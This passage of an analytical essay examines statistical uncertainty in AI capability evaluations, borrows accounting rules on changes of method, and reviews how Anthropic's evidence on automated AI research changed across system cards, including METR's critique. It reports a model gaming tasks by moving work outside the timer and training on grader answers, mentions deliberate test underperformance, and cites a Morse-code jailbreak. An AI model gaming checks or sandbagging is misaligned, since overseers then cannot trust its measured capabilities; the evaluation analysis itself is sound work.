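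Evaluators also have to decide what they are estimating, as actuaries do when they name their intended measure. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the test's own items, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the potential items similar to them.

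Evaluators can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like by running the test enough times. Generalized accuracy also covers items that could have been on the test but weren't, so its interval is wider. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, reports exact rates on fixed sets of test items, without error bars for each model. That is reasonable for benchmark accuracy, although a second run might give slightly different rates. But attackers choose their own targets, so a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous needs at least generalized accuracy.

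The simplest estimate of either quantity is the average score. Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard technique in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In a simple version, the chance p that a model solves an item depends on the model's ability a and the item's difficulty d:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d.

A model with an ability of 0.4 would solve an item of difficulty 0 about 60% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 17% of the time. The evaluators assume that difficulties follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimate its spread from the results. They can then average the model's chance of success over the whole distribution, including difficulties that no item on the test had.

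They applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the GLMM and the simple average gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but the GLMM's intervals were narrower. Two models could also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its new model beat the old one on a benchmark, without good evidence that it would do so on another test of the same kind.

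A generalized linear mixed model can also separate differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models' performance varied more between questions but was more consistent on each question. Repeated attempts would therefore probably help more on the fallacy task, a difference that can't be seen in the average scores.

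The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Evaluators can check some of them against the data, though this is difficult with only 20 items. A more basic assumption is that the items are like a random sample from the wider class. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If evaluators chose their simulated networks because they were easy to build, even a perfect estimate of generalized accuracy would describe only such networks.

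### Errors that no interval covers

Suppose a model scores 40% on 100 intrusion tasks, but weak elicitation makes that score 15 points lower than what an attacker could achieve. The standard error is about 4.9 points. With 10,000 tasks it would fall to about 0.5, and the result would look much more reliable, but the score would still be 15 points too low.

Evaluators may not learn until after release that their tests failed to elicit a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The document concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

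If a test leaks after the old model is trained but before the new one is, contamination can inflate only the new model's score. One defence is to keep the test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see.

If a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms on every run, repeating the test will only make the evaluators more confident in an underestimate of its capabilities.

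The grading can also be wrong. Developers often use another AI model as the judge, and it may favour one system's answers over another's. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding test items does not reduce this error and that only adding judges does.

Finally, the test may not measure the threat. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading if a benchmark has low construct validity (it doesn't measure what it is supposed to). For example, a model could repair 95% of the software bugs in a test and still be of little use for automating AI research.

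### Reporting the other errors

At a minimum, evaluators can say in words what their intervals leave out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper about training methods, says that its intervals cover variation between test prompts or items but not mistakes by the judge or differences between training runs. A system card could do the same and also say whether each omission is likely to make the score too high or too low.

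Evaluators can also report a range by changing the set-up and rerunning the test. NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2, January 2026) warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or task conditions. Researchers at Princeton University responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that evaluators should vary such things deliberately and report how performance changes. They had found that merely rewording an instruction could make an agent fail.

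A model might complete 12 of 20 intrusions with the standard tools, 10 with reworded prompts and 16 after fine-tuning. The developer could then report a score of 50% to 80%, depending on the set-up. This range covers only the set-ups that the evaluators thought to try, so it isn't a 95% confidence interval.

Rerunning a test can't settle whether it measures the right thing, so evaluators need probabilities for that. Suppose a model's results put it below the threshold. If the test is sound, the evaluators think there is a 2% chance that sampling error misled them and the model is really past the threshold. But they also think there is a 15% chance that the test is unsound and its result worthless. In that case they would go back to the 30% probability they held before testing. Overall, the probability that the model is past the threshold is

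0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 30% = 1.7% + 4.5% = 6.2%.

Even an infinitely long test would remove only the 1.7%. If the evaluators publish the inputs, a reader who thinks 15% is far too low an estimate of the chance that the test is unsound can redo the calculation.

These inputs depend on judgement, and experts disagree. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Their confidence differed greatly, and their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. The spread was also wider for models that could do harder tasks, which are the models that matter most. Estimates from AI models playing the part of experts were less uncertain than the humans' estimates and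 often lower for how much AI would help, so a developer that used them instead would probably get a more reassuring and more precise-looking number.

Even people who would distrust such a number may want developers to publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart work, predicts that developers' beliefs about the chance of catastrophe would prove poorly justified. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* still asks developers to put numbers on those beliefs so that others can criticise them.

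### Do missing intervals matter?

Many developers don't publish even the sampling error. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post on the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, says that they typically give single scores with no interval, and that this is especially alarming for extreme, unlikely risks such as a model gaining autonomy. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, responded on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that there was no deep reason for the omission, blaming "a mix of bad historical convention and laziness" and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience.

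Sanders added that OpenAI does measure error bars internally, but that they can be confusing. If a test has 150 questions on three topics, and one trained model answers each question ten times, even the sample size is ambiguous. He is right, but a developer can address this by stating in one sentence which kinds of variation its interval covers. A developer that has already calculated error bars has little excuse for leaving them out.

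Some people think the demand for uncertainty reporting is misguided. *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) quotes someone who called efforts to encourage it "a weird obsession with statistics". According to *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht objects to statistical checklists as a form of bureaucracy.

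A better reply to the critics is that sampling error is the smallest problem. It contributed only 1.7 of the 6.2 percentage points in the example above, and a narrow interval around a badly elicited score could give readers false confidence. This argument often holds for large tests, but it is less convincing when a developer rules out a capability after ten failed attempts, because sampling error alone means the true success rate could still be 26%.

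Sampling error also matters more when readers compare two models than when they judge one. If a developer tests both models the same way, weak tools or badly chosen tasks will probably affect both scores in the same direction, so these errors partly cancel in the difference. Sampling error doesn't, although a paired comparison reduces it. But if the developer changes its method between models, the errors from tools and tasks may no longer cancel, and a confidence interval doesn't measure how much of the difference they caused.

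## What do accounting rules require when a method or an estimate changes?

When a company changes how it calculates its profit, readers may not be able to tell whether the new figure differs from last year's because the business did better or worse or because the calculation changed. Readers of a system card have the same difficulty when its tests change. Actuaries must disclose a material change of method but don't have to measure its effect. Accountants usually have to measure the effect and often have to recalculate earlier years as well.

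Companies in many countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which covers such changes in IAS 8. The standard's previous title, *Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, named the three categories that matter here. According to IASB's *IAS 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (2026), the Board chose the current title in April 2024, when it moved some general requirements into IAS 8 from another standard. US companies follow ASC 250, part of the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Much of ASC 250 comes from FASB's *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 154, Accounting Changes and Error Corrections* (2005), which brought the American rules close to the international ones.

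### Policies, estimates and errors

IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* defines an accounting policy as a principle or practice that a company applies in preparing its accounts, such as its way of valuing stock. An accounting estimate is an amount of money that the company can't observe directly, such as the future cost of repairing products under warranty. A prior period error is an omission or misstatement in earlier accounts that arises because the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information that it had or could reasonably have obtained at the time.

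A company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy must recalculate the earlier years shown in its report (the comparatives) as if it had always used the new policy. A company that changes an estimate uses the new estimate from then on and does not recalculate earlier years, but it must disclose the nature and amount of the change. A company that finds a material error in earlier accounts must correct them.

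Suppose a company buys a machine for $1,000 and expects it to last ten years, so it counts $100 as a cost each year. After four years, heavier use means the machine will last only three more. The company spreads the remaining $600 over those three years, at $200 a year, and leaves the first four years' figures unchanged. But if an engineer had reported at the start that the machine would last seven years, and the company overlooked the report, the original figure was an error. The company would then have to correct the earlier years to about $143 each.

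When a company recalculates an old figure, it can use only what it could have known at the time. The IASB gives the example of a company that miscalculated how much sick leave it owed its employees. When it corrects the old figure, it must ignore an unusually severe flu season that came later.

American accountants use "restatement" only for corrections of errors, and call the recalculation that follows a change of policy "retrospective application". Accounting Today's *FASB converges with global standard on acct'g changes* reports that FASB narrowed the word after critics warned that readers would confuse the two. For AI evaluations, it is more useful to let "restatement" cover recalculating and republishing earlier results for either reason. But a developer should say which reason applies, because readers could otherwise mistake the rescoring of an old model on a better test for an admission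 of error.

### One company changes its method

FASB illustrates a change of policy with the fictional ABC Company, which changes how it values its inventory. If a company buys one item for $10 and later an identical one for $12, then sells one of them, it deducts a cost of $10 from the sale under the first-in, first-out method (FIFO) and $12 under the last-in, first-out method (LIFO). ABC used LIFO for its first two years and switched to FIFO at the start of its third. Its profits, before tax and a profit-sharing payment to staff, were as follows.

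| | Old method (LIFO) | New method (FIFO) |
|---|---|---|
| Second year | $1,000 | $1,060 |
| Third year | $870 | $900 |

If ABC had switched methods without restating the second year, readers would have compared that year's profit of $1,000 under the old method with the third year's $900 under the new one, and seen a fall of $100. But profit fell by $130 under the old method and by $160 under the new one, so the switch would have made the decline look smaller. ABC has to show both years side by side under the new method. In a note, it also gives the second-year figure it originally reported and what the third-year figure would have been under the old method.

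Before 2005, US companies accounted for most voluntary changes by adding the whole effect on past years to the current year's net income. A year's profit could therefore include a gain or loss that had nothing to do with that year's business.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A company has to recalculate its past figures when it changes an accounting policy, but not when it changes an estimate. The IASB treats a change in the measurement basis as a change of policy, and a change in a measurement technique or its inputs as a change of estimate. For example, a company changes policy if it stops valuing a rental building at its original cost and starts using the current market value. If it already uses the market value and finds a better way of estimating it, it changes an estimate.

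When a company has difficulty telling a change of accounting policy from a change of estimate, the IASB requires it to treat the change as a change of estimate. This saves work, but it also gives companies a reason to claim that the distinction is difficult. They still have to disclose the amount of the change, so readers learn roughly how much the new technique affected this year's figure.

Under FASB's rules, a company sometimes changes an estimate by changing a method and can't separate the two effects. For example, it may learn that a machine loses most of its usefulness early on, and so change how it spreads the machine's cost over its life. The company doesn't restate past years, as with any other change in estimate, but it must justify the new method as it would a new policy.

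### When a company may change its policy

Both FASB and IASB let a company change an accounting method when a new standard requires it, but not just because the company likes the result. FASB presumes that a company will keep a method once it has adopted it, and requires the company to show that an alternative is preferable. IASB allows a voluntary change only if the new method gives information that is reliable and more relevant.

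Neither board counts it as a change when a company adopts a method for events that are new or different in substance from earlier ones. AI developers would need a similar exception, since a test of a new ability may have no predecessor. But they could abuse the exception by claiming that every new model is different in substance. It shouldn't apply to a bug-fixing test, which measures much the same skill in two successive models even if their designs are very different.

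The IASB also bars companies from making up for an inappropriate accounting policy by disclosing it. A developer that admitted its test was saturated, but still relied on the result to conclude that risk was low, would break an equivalent rule.

#### The preferability letter

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires a US-listed company that voluntarily changes an accounting principle to file a letter from its independent accountant agreeing that the new method is preferable (*Financial Reporting Manual*, 2017). SEC staff have objected to changes when the company and its accountant couldn't show that the new method was better, and they warn that matching the rest of the industry may not be a good enough reason. A company doesn't need a letter for a change that a new standard requires, or for FASB's mixed case.

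The SEC introduced the letter in September 1975. *Instruction H(f) and Preferability* (1977), a law review article, describes the aim as allowing changes only where they improve financial reporting. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen objected strongly in its *Request for Action by Commission With Respect to Certain Rules and Pronouncements* (1976). It complained that auditors had to judge which method was preferable without agreed criteria, even where professional bodies had failed for years to reach a consensus, so two firms could reach opposite answers. It also argued that a method that is preferable for a company that adopts it is equally preferable for one that never changes. A letter supporting one client's new method could therefore embarrass many other clients that still used the old one.

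This objection would also apply to AI. An outside expert asked whether a new biology test was preferable to the old one would need criteria for judging such tests, and experts might disagree about whether realism matters more than repeatability. But the lack of criteria didn't make the American rule unworkable. *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2025), a handbook from KPMG, another large accounting firm, still explains when a company needs the letter. Even an expert with imperfect criteria could notice that a developer had replaced a demanding test with an easy one.

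### What the auditor must tell readers

The auditor also has to tell readers of the accounts about the change. PCAOB's *AS 2820* (2008), a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US listed companies, requires the auditor to check whether changes of accounting principle or corrections to earlier accounts have materially affected comparisons between years. For a change of principle, the auditor must establish that the new principle is generally accepted and that the company has accounted for the effect correctly, disclosed it adequately, and justified the new principle as preferable.

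If the change meets these conditions and has a material effect, the auditor adds a titled paragraph to the audit report, directly after the opinion, that refers readers to the company's explanation. If the effect is material but the change doesn't meet the conditions, the auditor must issue a qualified or adverse opinion. The SEC doesn't accept accounts with such an opinion as meeting its requirements.

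The auditor can drop the paragraph about the change in method after a year if the company has recalculated all the earlier years it shows. Otherwise, the auditor has to repeat it until every year in the report uses the new method. Developers could include a similar warning whenever a system card compares models they tested in different ways, and remove it once they have rescored the older models.

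Auditors don't flag every small change. An item can be material because of its size or its nature, according to KPMG, so a small error may be material if it alters a trend or turns a loss into a profit. In an AI evaluation, a 2-point correction that moved a model past a threshold could matter more than a 10-point correction to a model already far beyond it. The IASB also forbids companies to leave even immaterial errors uncorrected on purpose to achieve a particular presentation. Under a similar rule, a developer couldn't ignore a 1-point error because it was convenient.

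Materiality also affects how quickly a company must act. If an error made earlier accounts materially wrong, the company corrects and reissues them. If the error is material only to the current year's accounts, the company can correct the earlier figures the next time it presents them. Similarly, a developer could republish a system card at once if an error changed its verdict, and otherwise correct the score in the next card.

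### How US law left the detail to accountants

US lawmakers wrote almost none of these rules. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) presents their history as a possible model for AI. After the 1929 stock market crash, a private body called the American Institute of Accountants proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles". The principles built on methods that businesses had developed over centuries to understand their own finances. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 then required companies that sold shares to the public to register and to report their finances truthfully, regularly and in a standard format. Congress left the details to the accountants. In 1973, FASB, a private nonprofit, took over setting the standards.

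But the government backed the private standard-setters. According to Arthur Andersen's petition, the SEC had legal power to set accounting principles itself. In 1938, it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they used practices without "substantial authoritative support", a phrase it didn't define. In 1973, it announced that practices contrary to FASB's standards, including those FASB had yet to write, lacked such support. Arthur Andersen complained that the SEC had turned about 700 pages of private pronouncements into rules without following the proper procedure. Whatever the legal merits of that complaint, a company that ignored the private standards risked having its accounts rejected.

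O'Reilly, who co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, wants AI companies to share their best practices and eventually form a body to standardise them. According to a foreword to the 2025 republication of his essay, the project made little progress at first because a standard language for such a new technology was hard to find. Early accounting reformers had an easier start because businesses already broadly agreed on what profit and debt were.

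### Accounting categories in AI evaluation

The table below applies the accounting categories to five common changes in AI evaluation. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. A grader is the person, program or AI model that scores the evaluated model's answers.

| Change | Closest accounting category | What the developer would publish |
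|---|---|---|
| New scaffold | Estimate, if the aim is still to measure the most the model can do | The new model's scores with the old and new scaffolds |
| New test set | Policy | The older model's score on the new test, next to its original score |
| New grader | Estimate if the scoring rules stay the same, policy if they change | Old and new scores for the same set of answers |
| Reworded threshold | Policy | The older model's verdict under the new wording, and the new model's under the old |
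| Bug found | Error | The original and corrected scores, the cause, and any effect on the verdict |

A new grader is often the easiest change to deal with. A developer that has saved the older model's answers can score them with the new grader without running the model again.

New scaffolds are harder to classify because they can look like corrections. Suppose evaluators tested a model with the best scaffold available in 2025, and a new one in 2026 raises its score from 40% to 55%. The 2025 result wasn't an error, because nobody had the new scaffold. But if the evaluators had meant to let the model search the web in 2025 and a faulty setting blocked it, they should correct the old score as an error. A developer might prefer to announce "improved elicitation" in both cases, since that sounds like progress.

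The accounting treatment of estimates is also too lenient for AI. A company can leave its old depreciation figures unchanged because it still owns the same machine and the new estimate applies to the remaining cost. But two AI models are separate, so if the developer tests only the new one with the better scaffold, the older model's score stays out of date, and readers will compare the two anyway. FASB doesn't let companies show recalculated past figures after an ordinary change of estimate, but AI developers should publish theirs.

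Developers also should not copy the accounting ban on hindsight when they want to know how dangerous an old model is today, because an attacker who can still use last year's model will use this year's tools with it. The ban is useful for judging whether last year's evaluators did their job properly.

### A worked bridging run

Suppose model A scored 40% on the old test, and a year later model B scores 65% on a new one. B seems to have gained 25 points. The developer then runs A on the new test, and it scores 55%. A hasn't changed, so the 15-point rise from 40% to 55% comes from the method. The other 10 points, from 55% to 65%, come from the difference between the models:

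65 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (65 − 55) = 15 + 10.

The split between model and method depends on which model the developer uses for the bridging run. If B scored 45% on the old test, a bridging run with B would attribute 5 points to the model and 20 to the method. ABC Company's profits similarly fell by $160 under one method and $130 under the other. Neither split is wrong, and they may differ because the new test brings out abilities that B has and A lacks. A developer that can run both models on both tests should publish all four scores, as ABC does with its profits.

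Each score also has sampling error. If both tests have 100 independent items and the developer treats the scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference between the models runs from about −4 to +24 points. A paired comparison of the two models on the new test would narrow this interval. The interval for the 15-point difference runs from about 1 to 29 points, and the developer can't pair those results if the old and new tests contain different items.

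The IASB requires companies to disclose new standards that they haven't yet applied, along with whatever they know about the likely effect. A developer could likewise announce its next test in advance and publish its current model's score on that test as the bridging run. Critics would then find it much harder to dismiss the change as one of convenience, because the developer would have chosen the test before knowing how the next model would do.

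### Where the analogy fails

LIFO and FIFO both measure profit in dollars, but a percentage point on one test isn't equivalent to a percentage point on another. A developer therefore can't convert other models' scores by adding the 15 points from the example. If a third model scored 90% on the old test, adding 15 would predict an impossible 105% on the new one. The bridging run shows how one model's score changed, and a developer would need several models of different abilities to learn how the two tests relate. This is less of a problem when the items stay the same and only the scaffold changes.

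Accounting methods can also last for decades, while a test of AI capabilities may saturate within months, so FASB's presumption against change would make little sense for such tests. A developer that changes tests often could link them in a chain, comparing model A with model B on one test and model B with model C on the next. But if each link has an independent standard error of 5 points, four links have a combined standard error of 10, and differences in units also accumulate. The developer also has to build each link before the old test saturates.

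Sometimes nobody can rerun the older model, for instance because the developer has retired it. Accounting rules have an exemption for companies that can't apply a new method to earlier years, but only after they have made every reasonable effort to do so. In another of FASB's examples, a company has lost some of its early purchase records, so it applies its new method from the first year for which it has enough information. It must also explain why it couldn't go back further. A developer could rescore models as far back as possible and say where the comparable scores begin, or run the new model on the old test.

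FASB doesn't accept this excuse for earlier quarters of the same financial year. A company that can't recalculate them must wait until the start of a later year to change its method. An equivalent rule would stop a developer from switching tests halfway through a set of models it intends to compare. Developers also have more control over the problem than a company with lost records, since they can keep a retired model and its test set-up in working order. Outside evaluators can't do this if they rely on a developer for access.

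Even when a rerun is possible, it can be expensive. ABC could recalculate its profits from its own books, but an AI developer may have to pay for thousands of hours of computing or, if the test was a laboratory trial with novices, recruit new ones. Accounting Today reports that companies made a similar complaint about FASB's rule, arguing that the cost of recalculating past years would discourage them from making worthwhile changes. AI developers could likewise hold back improvements to a test if each one obliged them to retest all their earlier models.

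A developer can reduce the cost by rerunning one earlier model on a random sample of items. With 100 of 1,000 items, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points, compared with 1.6 for the full set. A sample that size can distinguish a 15-point effect from no effect, but not a 3-point effect. If a human trial is too expensive to repeat even on a small scale, the developer may only be able to say that it doesn't know how much the change of method affected the result.

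The most serious difference is that AI developers have no mandatory auditor. A listed company's outside auditor has to accept a new method and point out the change to readers, although this hasn't stopped companies from making their profits look better. An AI developer can decide by itself whether it has changed a policy, revised an estimate or corrected an error, and whether the effect is large enough to mention. An AI auditor would need the power to dispute those decisions.

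## How did Anthropic's evidence on automated AI research change from model to model?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published system cards for four of its leading models. In each, it concluded that the new model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but its main evidence was different every time. It pointed to tests that the first model had failed, while for the last model it relied mostly on what its staff had seen while working with the model.

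For Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could fully replace a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic worries that models which do AI research could speed up the creation of better models until nobody can assess the risks in time. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reworded the threshold. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

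| Model | Main evidence for the verdict | What had changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Scores well below the rule-out level on most automated tests, backed by a staff survey | Starting point for this comparison | Not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Scores at about the rule-out level, plus a survey of 18 heavy users | The tests no longer settled the question alone | The tests cover short tasks, and the job takes weeks of independent work |
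| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A survey of 16 staff | The tests dropped out as evidence, and the survey had a broader sample and no preset rule-out level | The tests were saturated, and heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Staff experience of daily work with the model | A trend measure and a list of failures joined the survey, under a reworded threshold | Formal tests miss what the model lacks, and only acceleration caused by AI should count |

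### Tests that the models outgrew

Anthropic's automated tests are tasks that take an expert between an hour and a week, such as speeding up a program that trains a small language model. A model that can't do most of them couldn't do a junior researcher's job, so failing them is strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Passing them is much weaker evidence of danger, because the job also requires planning, judgement and cooperation with colleagues over many weeks.

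With Opus 4, Anthropic could still cite tests the model had failed. In its best run on one task, the model made a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip, 73 times as fast, but the rule-out level for the hard version was 100. On the training task, it averaged a threefold speed-up, below the rule-out level of four. It also did worse than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a second set of tests based on Anthropic's own research work.

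Six months later, Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speed-up on the kernel task and a 16.5-fold speed-up on the training task. On the second set of tests it scored 0.604, just above the rule-out level of 0.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) called it noteworthy that the model had "just barely" reached the rule-out levels. That description fits the score of 0.604, but the training speed-up was four times the level Anthropic had set.

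By the time of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), most of the tests were saturated. The kernel task also showed how much scores depended on elicitation. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, the model's best speed-up was 190-fold, lower than its predecessor's. With an experimental scaffold, it was 427-fold. Anthropic had estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach even a 300-fold speed-up. Anthropic concluded that its tools were probably limiting the model's performance.

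Anthropic acknowledged that it had lost this evidence. It said that most of the tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold, that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model", and that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" with an unclear margin. It was less careful with the details, and repeated a sentence used since Opus 4 that described one set of tests as "load-bearing", just above results that it said were useless for ruling out the threshold.

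For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the scores only so that readers could compare models. It also reran the tests on Opus 4.6 after finding a bug in its set-up. The training speed-up rose from 34-fold for Opus 4.6 to 52-fold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the new model exceeded top human performance on all the tasks, but its own table shows that the model passed only 77% of the harder checks on a task to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), below the 90% threshold. That unsolved task was the only part of the old evidence Anthropic had left for ruling out the capability, and one task is weak grounds for doing so.

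Mythos Preview also found two new ways to cheat. On the training task, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs that failed its checks and had people review all the top scores.

### Two surveys with different respondents

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them from the 30 heaviest internal users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. To rule out that the model had passed the threshold, Anthropic required that fewer than half of them believe it could completely automate a junior researcher, and that their median estimate of its boost to their productivity be below threefold. None of the 18 thought the model had passed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement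 for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimated boost was 100%, or twofold.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people and deliberately included general researchers and infrastructure staff, reasoning that heavy users might have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do. This time it set no rule-out level. It said the survey was meant to inform its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides the verdict with the chief executive. It also said it would expect a model past the threshold to get many affirmative answers across most areas of work.

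The mean productivity boost fell from 220% to 152%, though Opus 4.6 was the stronger model on most tests. Anthropic pointed out that earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, which probably explains much of the fall. Asking some of the original 18 respondents about the new model would have shown how much of the fall it explains. Anthropic did ask respondents to compare the latest improvement with the one before it, which was the closest thing to a bridging run. None of them thought the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the previous one.

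The main question was whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and reported that they all either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card reported that 0 of 16 thought the model could become such a replacement within three months.

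Anthropic had good reason to ask, because several of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied danger, so the corrections could only lower the count. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

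Anthropic could have reached the same verdict from the original, uncorrected answers under the rule it used for Opus 4.5. Five of 16 is 31%, well under half, and the median boost was again twofold, though the questions in the two surveys weren't identical.

### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it concluded that there is a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), using non-public material that included the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR published two versions in May, the original assessing the report as METR received it and the updated one allowing for corrections that METR expected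 Anthropic to make.

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. Yet a 40% chance of replacing junior researchers within three months would be alarming. METR considered this a significant issue and suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents give any percentage.

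METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as negative. METR thought the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. The difference is small, but "none of the participants" covers all 16 people. METR dropped this objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to make the correction.

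METR considered several other problems minor. The survey's title referred to the threshold, and its introduction stated that staff's answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. This framing and placement could have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff might also have felt more pressure in a direct conversation with Anthropic than when filling in a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had access only to Anthropic's summaries. It also wanted more than 16 respondents and a better description of how long they had used the model.

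METR's more basic concern was that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work, which better survey wording wouldn't solve. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of such surveys. It especially doubted that staff could estimate what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

Even accurate answers would have left a gap in the argument, because a model could accelerate AI progress without completely replacing researchers. If it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

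METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would likely have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Extra information from Anthropic helped, but METR relied substantially on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating any dangerous field of research.

Those months of public use are good evidence that Anthropic's verdict was right, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for it in February, because this evidence only became available after the model's release. An accountant deciding whether last year's figures were an error would exclude such evidence as hindsight. METR's findings that the conclusion was correct and the evidence inadequate are therefore compatible.

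### Did the verdict matter?

Anthropic had tried to make the verdict matter less. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to meet a security standard it already applied to these models and argue convincingly that the model would not cause serious harm by pursuing its own goals. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to publish that argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. That way, it would comply with its policy without making difficult calls about borderline models. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

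This sensible precaution means a mistaken verdict on Opus 4.6 would probably have made little difference to the safeguards Anthropic's policy required. But people outside the company also use the verdict to judge how close AI is to automating research, and a sabotage risk report doesn't show that. Anthropic had said it did not expect these evaluations to be "load-bearing" in future. Yet in the February Risk Report, its conclusion about automated research depended on the capability verdict, which depended mainly on the survey.

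### Measuring the pace of progress

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and didn't follow up with any of them. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6.

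The published count rose from 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 to 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview, assuming the one and the four respondents counted for Mythos Preview are different people. The original count for Opus 4.6 was 5 of 16, however, so the share of original answers fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. These samples are too small to show whether opinion changed. But Mythos Preview was much more capable on Anthropic's other measures, so either respondents had raised their standard for replacing a junior colleague or the survey is too crude to distinguish the two models.

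Anthropic now also measured how fast its models were improving overall. It used a method based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into a single score. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can place models on one scale even after older benchmarks become too easy to tell newer models apart.

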